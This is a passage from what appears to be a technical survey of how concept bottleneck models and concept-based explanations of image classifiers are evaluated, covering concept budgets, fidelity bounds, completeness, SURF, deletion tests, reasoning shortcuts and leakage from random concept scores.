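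λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The result for k ≥ d holds because d independent linear combinations of d numbers determine those numbers. A model with many concepts can therefore match a black-box classifier even if its concept scores are meaningless.

Srivastava and colleagues proposed comparing models at a fixed number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for a class:

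NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

C is the number of classes, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i. To reach a chosen NEC, they train q with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, relax the penalty until the NEC is close to the target, and then remove the smallest remaining weights. They report accuracy at an NEC of 5, which is small enough for a person to inspect easily, and the average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

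One reason to fix the number is that models with more concepts have an unfair advantage. Another is that many bottlenecks use hundreds of concepts but show the user only the top five, so the explanation can leave out concepts that affect the prediction. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% to 98% of the predictions of three earlier methods changed. In their own model, already trained at an NEC of 5, 0.12% changed.

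The next table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5. Label-free CBM is an earlier method that takes concept names from a language model and learns their scores from CLIP.

| Dataset and frozen network | Random scores | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
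| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a low NEC controls leakage. The CLIP rows mostly support this, but in the last row random scores beat label-free CBM by 15 points and come within 7 of VLG-CBM, probably because this ResNet-18 had already learned to tell the bird species apart. The limit of five also applies to each species separately, so q can use the five of the 512 random scores that best predict each one. The theorem limits the total number of concepts, so it gives no guarantee about this case.

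VLG-CBM's own result on CUB is doubtful for another reason. A language model proposes concepts for each class, and an object detector then looks for them only in images of that class. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, observe that a concept marked present only in images of one species is almost the same as the species label. When they used random words as concepts, the method still came close to black-box accuracy with one or two concepts per prediction. This is the lookup problem again, and limiting the number of concepts can't solve it, since one such concept is enough to predict the species. When the detector searched every image for every concept, accuracy dropped, and real concepts did only slightly better than random words when few concepts were used.

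### Fixed concept budgets in later work

De Santis and colleagues also object that NEC restricts the vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts for the whole dataset, although a varied class may need different concepts for different images. Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), multiplies each concept's score by its weight and counts how many of the products with the largest absolute values are needed to reach a share τ of the total absolute value. It averages this count over images and classes. NCC equals NEC at τ = 1, but they use τ = 0.95.

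As expected, switching from NEC to NCC made more difference on the dataset with fewer classes. On a skin-lesion dataset with seven classes, the model used 29 concepts and reached 69.4% accuracy at an NEC of 5, compared with 47 concepts and 72.8% at an NCC of 5. On CUB, which has 200 species, accuracy rose only from 72.5% to 73.7%.

Their comparison also shows that the gap between two methods can depend heavily on the budget. At an NCC of 5 on CUB, their model beat label-free CBM by 15.6 points, but its average lead over budgets from 5 to 30 was 3.1 points. De Santis and colleagues concede that a fixed budget doesn't eliminate leakage, because models trained on random words remain far more accurate than chance.

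There is no standard budget. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares models with an NEC of roughly 25 to 34. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 65.7% accuracy on the scene dataset SUN397 with 20 concepts, while its CLIP baseline needs about 70 concepts to reach the same accuracy. Accuracies from papers with different budgets aren't directly comparable, even on the same dataset.

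*Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports NEC together with the accuracy of the same design using random concepts. On CIFAR-10, a post-hoc bottleneck with an NEC of 57 scored 91.2%, compared with 89.2% for random concepts. The paper's own model, which arranges its concepts in a hierarchy, scored 91.6% with an NEC of 7, compared with 76.5% for random concepts. The two models are almost equally accurate, but replacing their concepts with random ones lowers accuracy by about 2 points in the first and 15 in the second. Comparing a model with random concepts at the same NEC is therefore more informative than reporting accuracy or NEC alone.

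*AnyBottle* (2026) reports how many concepts a model needs to reach 90%, 95% or 98% of its full accuracy. On three of its image datasets, 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90%. With this measure, evaluators don't have to choose the number of concepts in advance, but a model with low full accuracy has an easier target, so the count is useful only alongside that accuracy.

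## Measuring how closely the pipeline matches the original model

The accuracies in the last section compare q's answers with the true species. An explanation of an existing network f should also account for f's mistakes, so it is usually measured by fidelity, the agreement between the pipeline's labels and f's. Papers use different names for these measures. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) uses "faithfulness" for the accuracy of labels predicted from concepts, which most other papers would call task accuracy.

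### How much agreement follows from accuracy

| | f is right | f is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline is right | Labels match | Labels differ |
| Pipeline is wrong | Labels differ | Labels match only if both make the same mistake |

Task accuracy counts all the images in the top row, while fidelity counts those in the top left cell and the shared mistakes in the bottom right. When both models are fairly accurate, most images fall in the top left cell, so the models often agree even if neither learned anything from the other.

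On CUB, f is right on 82.7% of images and the sequential bottleneck on 75.7%. Their mistakes together cover at most 17.3 + 24.3 = 41.6% of the images, so both are right, and agree, on at least 58.4%. They can't agree on more than 93%, because f is right on at least 7% of images that the bottleneck gets wrong. For any two accuracies A₁ and A₂ that add up to at least 1,

A₁ + A₂ − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |A₁ − A₂|

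If the two models' errors were independent, both models would be right on 0.827 × 0.757 ≈ 62.6% of images, so a fidelity between 60% and 70% would not be evidence that one model imitates the other.

The next table applies the bounds to Kazhdan and colleagues' results. The last column is also calculated from their averages, so it ignores the variation between runs.

| Pipeline | Task accuracy | Possible fidelity | Measured fidelity | Share of f's mistakes that the pipeline repeats |
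|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential bottleneck | 75.7% | 58.4–93.0% | 77.5% | 10–55% |
| CME | 70.8% | 53.5–88.1% | 74.4% | 21–60% |
| Net2Vec | 69.8% | 52.5–87.1% | 73.8% | 23–62% |

The bottleneck agrees with f more often than CME does, even though CME's q was trained on f's labels and the bottleneck was not trained to imitate f. The bottleneck's higher accuracy is enough to explain this. The bottleneck's agreement with f is 14.9 points higher than we would expect if the two models made mistakes independently, and CME's is 15.8 points higher. The difference between these figures is much smaller than the variation between CME's runs. We should expect some excess agreement between any two bird classifiers, since a blurred photograph is hard for both to classify.

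The last column is more relevant to imitation, but the published figures only narrow it to a wide range. CME is right on only 70.8% of images, so at least 3.6 points of its 74.4% fidelity must come from mistakes it shares with f. Since f is wrong on 17.3% of images, CME repeats at least a fifth of f's mistakes, and possibly as many as three-fifths. A study could settle this by reporting fidelity separately for the images that f misclassifies. It should also report the fidelity of a reference model that never saw f's outputs, because a score of 74% is less impressive if the reference scores 77.5%.

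The bounds can also reveal imitation. Sarkar and colleagues trained a network with two branches that share their image features. One branch predicts the label directly, and the other predicts concepts and then a label from the concepts. Training penalises any difference between the two labels. On CUB, without concept annotations, the direct branch was right on 63.1% of images and the concept branch on 61.5%, but they agreed on 97.5%, which their accuracy can't explain. Both were right on at most 61.5% of images, so they made the same mistake on at least 36%, out of the 36.9% that the direct branch got wrong.

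Even so, we can learn little about the concepts from this result. Training can move both branches toward each other, so the concept branch doesn't have to explain a network that already exists. High fidelity also evidently doesn't require concepts that match their names. Adding concept annotations brought the concept scores closer to the annotated values (an average distance of 1.14 instead of 1.29), but fidelity fell slightly, to 95.9%.

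### The completeness score

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) avoids depending on one choice of q, as Kůr and colleagues later did, by measuring how well the concepts would perform if used in the best possible way. The paper divides f at one layer into a first part that computes activations and a second part, h, that turns them into a label. Each concept is a direction in the space of activations. The concept scores v(x) record how strongly the activations at each place in the image point in each direction, with weak matches set to zero.

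A function g then tries to rebuild the activations from these scores, and h computes a label from the result:

completeness = (sup_g P[h(g(v(x))) = y] − a) / (P[f(x) = y] − a)

Here y is the true label, a is the accuracy of random guessing, and "sup" is the least upper bound over all functions g. A completeness of 1 means the concept scores are enough to reach f's accuracy, and 0 means they allow no better accuracy than guessing.

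Yeh and colleagues give an example in which judging concepts one at a time would fail. Suppose each of m concepts is present or absent with equal probability, independently of the others, and f outputs "yes" when the number of present concepts is odd. Completeness is 1 with all m concepts but falls to 0 if any one is removed, because the remaining m − 1 give no information about the output. T-CAV might miss these concepts altogether because it measures the effect of a small step in one direction, whereas each concept's effect here depends on all the others.

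The formula compares the rebuilt labels with the true labels, so it measures recovered accuracy rather than fidelity. The same ratio for CME on CUB would be (70.8 − 0.5) / (82.7 − 0.5) ≈ 0.86, even though CME and f disagree on a quarter of the images. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) works with a version that targets the model's own output. For one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no classifier, it shows that the main term of the score has a simple form:

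½ + ½ Σ |E[f(x) | c = ℓ]| · P(c = ℓ)

The concept c and the output f(x) take the values +1 and −1, and the sum runs over the two values ℓ. Suppose half the images show a red head, and f outputs +1 ("woodpecker") for 90% of them and for 30% of the rest. The conditional averages of f(x) are then 0.8 and −0.4, and the score is 0.8. The score is the accuracy of the best guess of f's output from the concept alone, which is right for 90% of the images with a red head and 70% of the rest. In this case there is no need to train g, which the paper notes can take a long time.

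With many concepts, g has to be learned. Yeh and colleagues use a two-layer neural network with 500 hidden units and keep h fixed so that the score still depends on the model under study. This safeguard is limited, because a flexible enough g can learn which label the concept scores imply and produce any activations that make h output that label. The score then measures how much the concept scores reveal about the label, regardless of what h does with its ordinary activations.

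### Reconstruction in ICE

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, avoid a learned g by choosing concepts from which they can rebuild the activations directly. Their method, ICE, collects the activations at every position of many images of one class into a matrix V, with one row for each position and one column for each channel of the layer. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product is close to V:

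V = SP + U

Each row of P is a concept direction, S holds the concept scores, and U is the part that the concepts miss. To test the explanation, ICE replaces V with SP and runs the rest of the network. One of its measures is the share of images whose label stays the same, which is ordinary fidelity. The other is the relative error in the score f̂(x) of the true class:

relative error = Σ |f(x) − f̂(x)| / Σ |f(x)|

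Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of finding S and P on two ResNet50 networks, one for ImageNet and one for CUB, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. Principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative values, gave the highest fidelity. Non-negative factorisation came close but fell behind as the number of concepts grew, and clustering was worst because it assigns each position to a single concept. Zhang and colleagues still recommend non-negative factorisation because people in their experiments found its concepts easier to interpret. The fidelity figures are somewhat inflated because the label comparison counted only five candidate classes, which gave the rebuilt activations fewer chances to produce a wrong label.

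When ICE uses the last layer before the classifier, its explanation leaves out a known quantity. If W holds the classifier's weights for a class and b is a constant, the class score is

average(S)PW + average(U)W + b

The averages run over the positions in the image. A user sees the concept scores in S and the concept weights PW, but not the contribution of U. Zhang and colleagues suggest discarding the original final layers and using the approximation as the classifier when exact explanations matter. With 30 or more concepts, this lowers accuracy by 2 to 5 points. The explanation then matches the model completely, because the concepts have become a bottleneck that every prediction passes through.

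### How a surrogate can hide a poor explanation

All these tests need a surrogate, a function that turns the explanation into a predicted output. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue that the surrogate represents the reasoning a person must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If a user sees five concept scores but the surrogate is a neural network with a million parameters, a good match shows that the network can compute the label from those scores, which the user can't do.

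They also object that the completeness score and ICE's measure both ignore the importance an explanation assigns to each concept. An explanation that lists the right concepts for a woodpecker but rates the red head as irrelevant and the background as decisive could get the same score as one with the correct weights. Both measures also check only the predicted or the true class, so they miss large errors in the other outputs.

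Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, allows only a weighted sum. For class i, the surrogate multiplies each concept's score vᵢₖ(x) by the importance αᵢₖ given in the explanation, and adds the products:

ûᵢ(x) = Σₖ αᵢₖ vᵢₖ(x)

Nothing in this formula needs training. Let uᵢ be the network's raw score for class i and rᵢ the probability it assigns to that class, and let a hat mark the surrogate's versions. For N images and C classes, the two SURF errors are

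raw-score error = (1/NC) Σₓ Σᵢ |uᵢ(x) − ûᵢ(x)|

probability error = (1/2N) Σₓ Σᵢ |rᵢ(x) − r̂ᵢ(x)|

The probability error is the average share of probability that the surrogate places on the wrong classes, so it lies between 0 and 1. It depends mainly on the few classes with high probability. The raw-score error treats all classes equally but has no natural scale, which makes it hard to compare between networks. Kumar and Ahuja therefore report both.

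### Checking the measures with random explanations

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose ranking they already knew. They used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. The network's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations, so they could build an exact explanation by taking each class's weight vector as its only concept and the vector's length as the concept's importance. They made a second explanation by replacing the importances with random numbers, and a third by also replacing the concept directions with random ones. A sound measure should give the exact explanation a perfect score and the fully random one the worst score.

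| Measure | Exact explanation | Random importances | Random directions and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness-style: label agreement | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Completeness-style: probability error | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE: label agreement | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ICE: probability error | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF: label agreement | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF: probability error | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

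The completeness-style surrogate wrongly scores the exact explanation below noise, with 9% agreement versus 97.6%. Its perceptron has about a million adjustable parameters, probably enough to learn a separate response to each class's random score, so in effect the surrogate learned to classify the images itself.

The 9% needs a different explanation, because by Yeh and colleagues' definition the exact explanation should do at least as well as f. In this version of the test, the perceptron receives one class's concept score t at a time and must turn it into activations. One simple solution is to multiply t by a fixed vector w whose dot product with each class's weight vector equals that vector's length. Such a w exists if the roughly 100 weight vectors are linearly independent, which is very likely in 2,048 dimensions. Training evidently didn't find this solution or one as good. Yeh and colleagues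 gave g all the concept scores together, so the result doesn't carry over directly to their experiments. But it shows that a published completeness score may depend heavily on how well g was trained.

ICE's measure fails only because it never uses the importances. That omission matters if the user will see the importances, but it is not a defect for someone who wants to know how much information the concepts preserve.

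SURF ranks the three explanations correctly, but the test favors it. The exact explanation is a copy of the last layer, and SURF's surrogate has the same form as that layer, so an error of zero was certain. The random settings are a fairer test, and there the probability error is almost the same for an explanation with the right directions (0.862) as for pure noise (0.883). This is probably because random importances between 0 and 1 shrink the class scores, which makes the probabilities nearly equal across classes even when the right class still comes first. Label agreement has the opposite weakness, since it stays at 97.5% even when every importance is wrong.

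### Seven methods under SURF

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods that discover concepts without annotations. Each method found five concepts per class for the same ResNet-50.

| Method | Source of the concepts | Label agreement | Probability error | Raw-score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |
| ConceptSHAP | Training for completeness | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
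| CRAFT | Repeated non-negative factorisation | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ICE | Non-negative factorisation | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| MCD | Subspaces instead of single directions | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| HU-MCD | Subspaces, with an image segmentation model | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| Sparse autoencoder | A network that rebuilds activations from a few active units | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |

Five of the seven methods reproduce the network's label at least 90% of the time, so most score very well on ordinary fidelity. They match the network's probabilities much less closely. Even the best method, the sparse autoencoder, places almost a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. In raw-score error, the first four methods do no better than the fully random explanation, which scored 3.17.

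Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. That is right if the explanation has to account for all the outputs, but harsh if it only has to account for the label. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 99%, and the surrogate gives it 60% and spreads the rest over other animals. The label is the same and the ranking may be too, but the probability error is at least 0.39. Part of the error can therefore come simply from the surrogate being less confident than the network.

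One cause is that most of the methods find each class's concepts using only images of that class. The concepts for "cat" may describe cats well but give meaningless "cat" scores for photographs of pianos, and SURF counts the error for every such image. Label agreement may not drop as long as the meaningless scores stay below the score of the right class. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for the full class score only by adding a residual like ICE's U, which the user can't interpret.

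The ranking also changes with the task. On CelebA, with a small network that predicts facial attributes, MCD had a lower raw-score error than the sparse autoencoder (2.83 against 3.16) and matched more of the network's attribute predictions (96.6% against 81.9%). For a network that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimates by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's differed by 32.6 years. The network's estimates were off from the true ages by about 5 years.

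SURF applies only to the final layer, where class scores are weighted sums of the activations. At earlier layers, the relation between activations and class scores is non-linear, so a weighted sum could fail even for a correct explanation. SURF therefore measures how well an explanation reproduces the network's last and simplest step, and leaves out how the network computes the activations from pixels. It also doesn't measure whether the concepts are useful to people. The exact explanation in the random check had one concept per class, which amounts to explaining "cat" by a high score for "cat". For this reason, Kumar and Ahuja want researchers to report SURF alongside a test of interpretability.

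Researchers also disagree about whether a weighted sum is the right surrogate. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, replace ICE's linear model with a decision tree, partly because people find numerical weights hard to interpret and because a tree can show how concepts interact. *TraNCE* (2025) argues that a valid decomposition of image activations should use non-linear reconstruction. It also criticises evaluation by fidelity alone and proposes a score that combines fidelity with coherence.

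The case for a simple reconstruction is still strong, because a non-linear one may recover the activations better without making the explanation easier to follow. But five concepts for each of about 100 classes make around 500 terms, too many to add up mentally. A short tree could be easier to follow than SURF's sum.

### Removing and keeping concepts

In a deletion test, the tester removes the concepts that the explanation ranks highest and runs the model again, so the test needs no surrogate of this kind. If the explanation is right, removing these concepts should harm the prediction more than removing others. A retention test keeps only the top concepts, which should be enough to preserve the prediction.

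The methods differ in what they delete. ACE paints the relevant image segments grey, MCD fills them in with plausible content, and one of CDISCO's tests sets network weights to zero. CRAFT sets a concept's score to zero, rebuilds the activations and measures the change in the class score. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, turn deletion into a single number. For each concept C, they compute the average loss in the model's output per deleted segment,

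drop(C) = (1/n_C) · average of [f(x) − f(x without C)]

where f(x) is the model's output for the class and n_C is the number of segments that belong to the concept. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these drops and the importances in the explanation. A correlation ignores scale, so importances that are all ten times too large get the same score as correct ones. SURF would penalise them heavily.

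*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests with random controls. Its model computes concept scores for the image and for each class name. To score a class, it multiplies the two sets of scores concept by concept, adds the five largest products and rescales the sum. Without deletion, it classifies 81.74% of ImageNet images and 76.46% of CUB images correctly. The random controls use only concepts that contributed positively to the prediction. The table gives the accuracy after deletion.

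| Dataset and number of concepts | Keep the top ones | Keep random ones | Remove the top ones | Remove random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet, 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| ImageNet, 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |
| CUB, 1 | 40.4% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 58.8% |
| CUB, 3 | 72.6% | 57.2% | 7.6% | 27.2% |
| CUB, 5 | 76.5% | 75.0% | 2.0% | 8.5% |

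The top concepts beat the random ones in every row. The random controls are fairly demanding because, according to Shi and colleagues, a prediction typically involves only about ten candidate concepts, so five random ones will often include several of the top five.

Some of the results follow from the model's design, however. Keeping only the top five concepts restores full accuracy on CUB, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that these concepts hold most of the evidence. But the model uses only five concepts for each class, and no concept can count against a class. Keeping the predicted class's five concepts therefore leaves its sum unchanged and can only lower the sums of other classes, so the result was almost certain whatever the concepts meant. The effect of removing concepts is less predictable, but it also mostly confirms that taking the largest terms out of a sum lowers it more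 than taking out smaller ones. These tests are more informative when a method estimates importance indirectly, as CRAFT does, than when the importances are the terms the model adds up.

Comparing accuracy after concepts are deleted can also mislead if the models started at different accuracies. Sarkar and colleagues set every concept score above a threshold to zero and compared the remaining accuracies, treating lower as better. On CUB, their model without concept annotations fell from 61.5% to 34.4%, a loss of 27.1 points, while a standard bottleneck fell from 64.2% to 36.1%, a loss of 28.1. Their model had the lower final accuracy even though the bottleneck lost more. They didn't report a control with randomly chosen scores deleted, so it is unclear how much of either loss would have followed from deleting any large set of scores.

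### Unnatural inputs and other objections

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether, for two reasons. First, it is unclear how to delete a concept, since setting a value to zero may leave traces of the concept elsewhere or disturb other concepts. Second, as with occlusion, a drop may reflect how unusual the altered input is. This applies to concept scores as much as to pixels, because a list of concepts that describes a yellow crown and no other part of the bird is unlike anything the model was trained on. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that exploits this weakness, in which the attackers changed only how a model behaved on unnatural inputs and so hid its reliance on features that it still used for ordinary inputs.

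Random controls partly address this objection. Removing three random concepts also makes an unusual input, but on ImageNet it leaves the multimodal model with 47.8% accuracy rather than 12.9%. However, removing large scores changes the input more than removing small ones. How unnatural the result is also depends on the model. For any image, most concept scores in the multimodal bottleneck are zero or close to it, so a few more zeros disrupt the input less than a grey patch disrupts a photograph.

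Better deletion methods wouldn't solve the problem of redundancy. If a red head and a long beak are each enough for f to recognise a woodpecker, removing either one leaves the label unchanged, and both look unimportant. In Yeh and colleagues' example with an odd number of concepts, removing any single one ruins the prediction. An analyst therefore can't infer from the drop for one concept how much it contributes in combination with others. Testing groups of concepts helps, but the number of possible groups doubles with every concept added.

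Surrogate tests avoid unnatural inputs because they run the network only on ordinary images. Their weakness is that they measure how often the surrogate's predictions match the network's without changing the images to test what the network uses. Suppose f recognises woodpeckers by tree trunks, and almost every woodpecker in the test set sits on one. A surrogate that uses "red head" will match f on nearly all of these images, so its fidelity will be high even though f does not use the head. Deleting the head from the image would show this, because f's prediction would hardly change.

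The two kinds of test can also rank the same methods differently. HU-MCD's developers had used a deletion test to argue that it was more faithful than MCD. Using SURF, Kumar and Ahuja found that HU-MCD was more faithful only when both methods used few concepts. With more concepts, MCD matched the network better. These results are compatible because the deletion test measures the effect of removing concepts, while SURF measures the error in a weighted sum. A claim that one method is "more faithful" therefore means little without the name of the test and the number of concepts.

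## When label accuracy does not come from the concepts

A bottleneck model doesn't have to match a separate network, but a correct label still doesn't show that the model reached it through the concepts. The label predictor may receive information that never passes through the concept scores (a bypass). The scores may carry information beyond the concepts they are named for (leakage). Or errors in the concept values may cancel out when q combines them. In each case, a user who sees a high score for "red head" beside a correct "woodpecker" would misunderstand how the model got its answer.

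### Wrong concepts that give the right label

Suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present (y = c₁ XOR c₂), and p gets both concepts wrong on every image.

| True c₁, c₂ | Values from p | True label | Label computed from p's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Concept accuracy is 0% and task accuracy is 100%, even though q applies the correct rule and receives only the concept values. The label loss is zero for both this p and the correct one, so training on labels alone favours neither.

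Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules call this a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023) analysed the problem in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Let α be the function that maps the true concept list to the list p outputs. The labels stay correct if q(α(c)) = q(c) for every list c that occurs. Under the XOR rule, two lists lead to each label, so α can map each of the four lists to either of the two lists with the same label. Therefore 2⁴ = 16 functions keep every label correct, but only one of them also keeps every concept correct.

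If p is restricted so that each predicted value can depend only on its own concept, only two functions remain, the correct one and the one that inverts both concepts. A single image with an annotated value for c₁ would then rule out the inversion. For y = c₁ AND c₂, 27 functions preserve the labels without this restriction, and only the correct one remains with it. The number of possible shortcuts therefore depends on both the task's rule and the design of p.

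A driving model that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light is a more practical case. If p confuses the two, the model still stops whenever it should. The error would matter if the rule changed, for example to let ambulances pass red lights when no pedestrian is crossing. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) built rsbench, a suite of tasks with known rules, to study such errors. It measures concept quality as well as label accuracy and includes a procedure for checking whether a task allows shortcuts.

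A concept score is unlikely to be completely inverted when p learns from annotated concepts, as in the bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues. When concept annotations are missing or unreliable, high label accuracy does little to rule out inversion. It does even less when q is learned rather than a fixed rule, because a learned q can compensate for an inverted score by reversing the sign of one weight.

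### How a correct concept can leak

Leakage can occur even when all the predicted concept values are correct. Suppose y = c₁ OR c₂, and p gives concept 1 a score of 0.9 when it is present, 0.4 when only concept 2 is present, and 0.1 when neither is. With a cutoff of 0.5, p classifies concept 1 correctly on every image. But q can compute the label from this score alone, because y is 1 exactly when the score is above 0.1.

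Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained bottlenecks on this rule in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* and saw a similar pattern. When they weighted the concept loss at only λ = 0.01, the scores for concept 1 were distributed more like the label than like the concept.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that graded concept scores can carry label information that yes-or-no predictions lack. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that jointly trained bottlenecks encode information about the label beyond the concepts. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) proposed remedies for this leakage, including yes-or-no concept values and a side channel for information the concepts miss.

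Yes-or-no values remove the difference between 0.4 and 0.1, but they don't fully solve the problem. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a list of class-level values still identifies the species.

### Why random scores can support high accuracy

Random concept scores are the extreme case of leakage, since they mean nothing and can still lead to the right label. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain that q can classify as well as the network did if it can reconstruct the network's activations from the scores.

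Let a be the list of d activations for an image. Suppose the activations of all images lie in a subspace with only m dimensions, where m is much smaller than d. Then a = Uz, where the columns of U are m fixed directions and z holds the m numbers that vary between images. A matrix P of random numbers turns the activations into K scores:

s = Pa = PUz

If K is at least m, the columns of PU are linearly independent with probability 1. This makes it possible to solve for z, and so for the activations:

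a = U(PU)⁺s

The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which serves as an inverse for matrices that aren't square. If the original network computes its class scores as Wa, q only has to compute WU(PU)⁺s, which is a single matrix applied to the random scores.

For example, suppose m = 2, z = (2, 1), and the two random scores are z₁ + 2z₂ = 4 and 3z₁ − z₂ = 5. Neither score has a meaning, but together they give z₁ = (4 + 2 × 5)/7 = 2 and z₂ = (3 × 4 − 5)/7 = 1.

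The theorem of Srivastava and colleagues guaranteed zero error only when there were at least as many random scores as activations. Here m scores are enough. If 2,048 activations varied in only 100 directions, 100 random scores would be enough.

Real activations are unlikely to lie exactly in a flat subspace. For a curved surface of dimension m, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about distances under random projection. With probability 1 − ρ, the scores preserve all distances to within a relative error ε if K is of the order of

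m · log(dVR / (τε)) · log(1/ρ) / ε²

V, R and τ describe the volume, regularity and curvature of the surface. The required K grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with d. This result is weaker than the one for flat subspaces. It guarantees that the scores preserve the geometry, but a linear q may not be able to undo the projection, and nobody can calculate the K needed for a given network because the constant is unknown. Schmalwasser and colleagues also stress that the assumption of a low-dimensional surface may fail in some settings.

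To test the idea, they drew random weights, scaled each concept's weights to unit length, froze them, and trained only a linear q. They did this for CUB, Elements, and the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As K grew, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. They also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the activations from the random scores, and its error fell steadily as K grew. Bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size.

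The decoder supports the reconstruction account but doesn't prove that q works this way. Reconstruction generally needs a weighted mixture of all the scores, which would help explain why random scores usually do much worse when each class is limited to five.

Tapli and colleagues obtained over 85% accuracy with random strings as concepts. They propose checking a concept set before training. A vision-language model measures how similar an image is to each concept, and a softmax converts the similarities into probabilities rⱼ. They then compute the entropy −Σ rⱼ log rⱼ, which is low when only a few concepts fit the image. This check can reveal an irrelevant concept set, but not leakage in a trained bottleneck, because the calculation doesn't use the bottleneck's scores.

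Learning the concepts correctly doesn't prevent leakage either. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured leakage on Elements using a metric from Schoen and colleagues, which measures how much irrelevant concepts contribute to the prediction. A projection trained on true labels had a concept error of zero, but the classifier trained on its scores had a leakage of 0.56. A projection trained on unrelated images had a higher concept error, 0.49, but less leakage, 0.41.

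### Finding a bypass with probes

One way to look for a bypass is to train a new classifier, or probe, on the concept scores alone and compare its accuracy with the full model's. Saralajew and colleagues do this with logistic regression. Below, A(model) is the accuracy of the model's own label predictor, and every other A is the accuracy of a probe trained on the quantity in brackets.

| Measure | Formula | What a large value suggests |
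|---|---|---|
| Bypass gap | A(model) − A(scores) | The label predictor uses information outside the scores |
| Encoding gap | A(scores) − A(rounded scores) | Graded scores carry information that yes-or-no values lack |
| Embedding gap | A(embeddings) − A(scores) | Internal vectors carry information that the scores lack |

The embedding gap applies to concept embedding models. For each concept, such a model computes one vector for "present", v⁺, and one for "absent", v⁻, and mixes them according to the concept's score ĉ:

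v = ĉv⁺ + (1 − ĉ)v⁻

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors. In the audit, each vector held 16 numbers, so the label predictor received 1,792 numbers, while a user would see 112 scores.

| Model and training labels | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on embeddings | Bypass gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 7.2 |
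| Joint bottleneck, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – | 3.6 |
| Embedding model, instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 15.3 |
| Joint bottleneck, instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – | 1.0 |

With instance-level labels, the embedding model is 15.3 points more accurate than a probe on its scores, and a probe on its embeddings closes the whole gap. This is good evidence that the label predictor uses information a user can't see. The gap is smaller with class-level labels, perhaps because those scores already identify most species.

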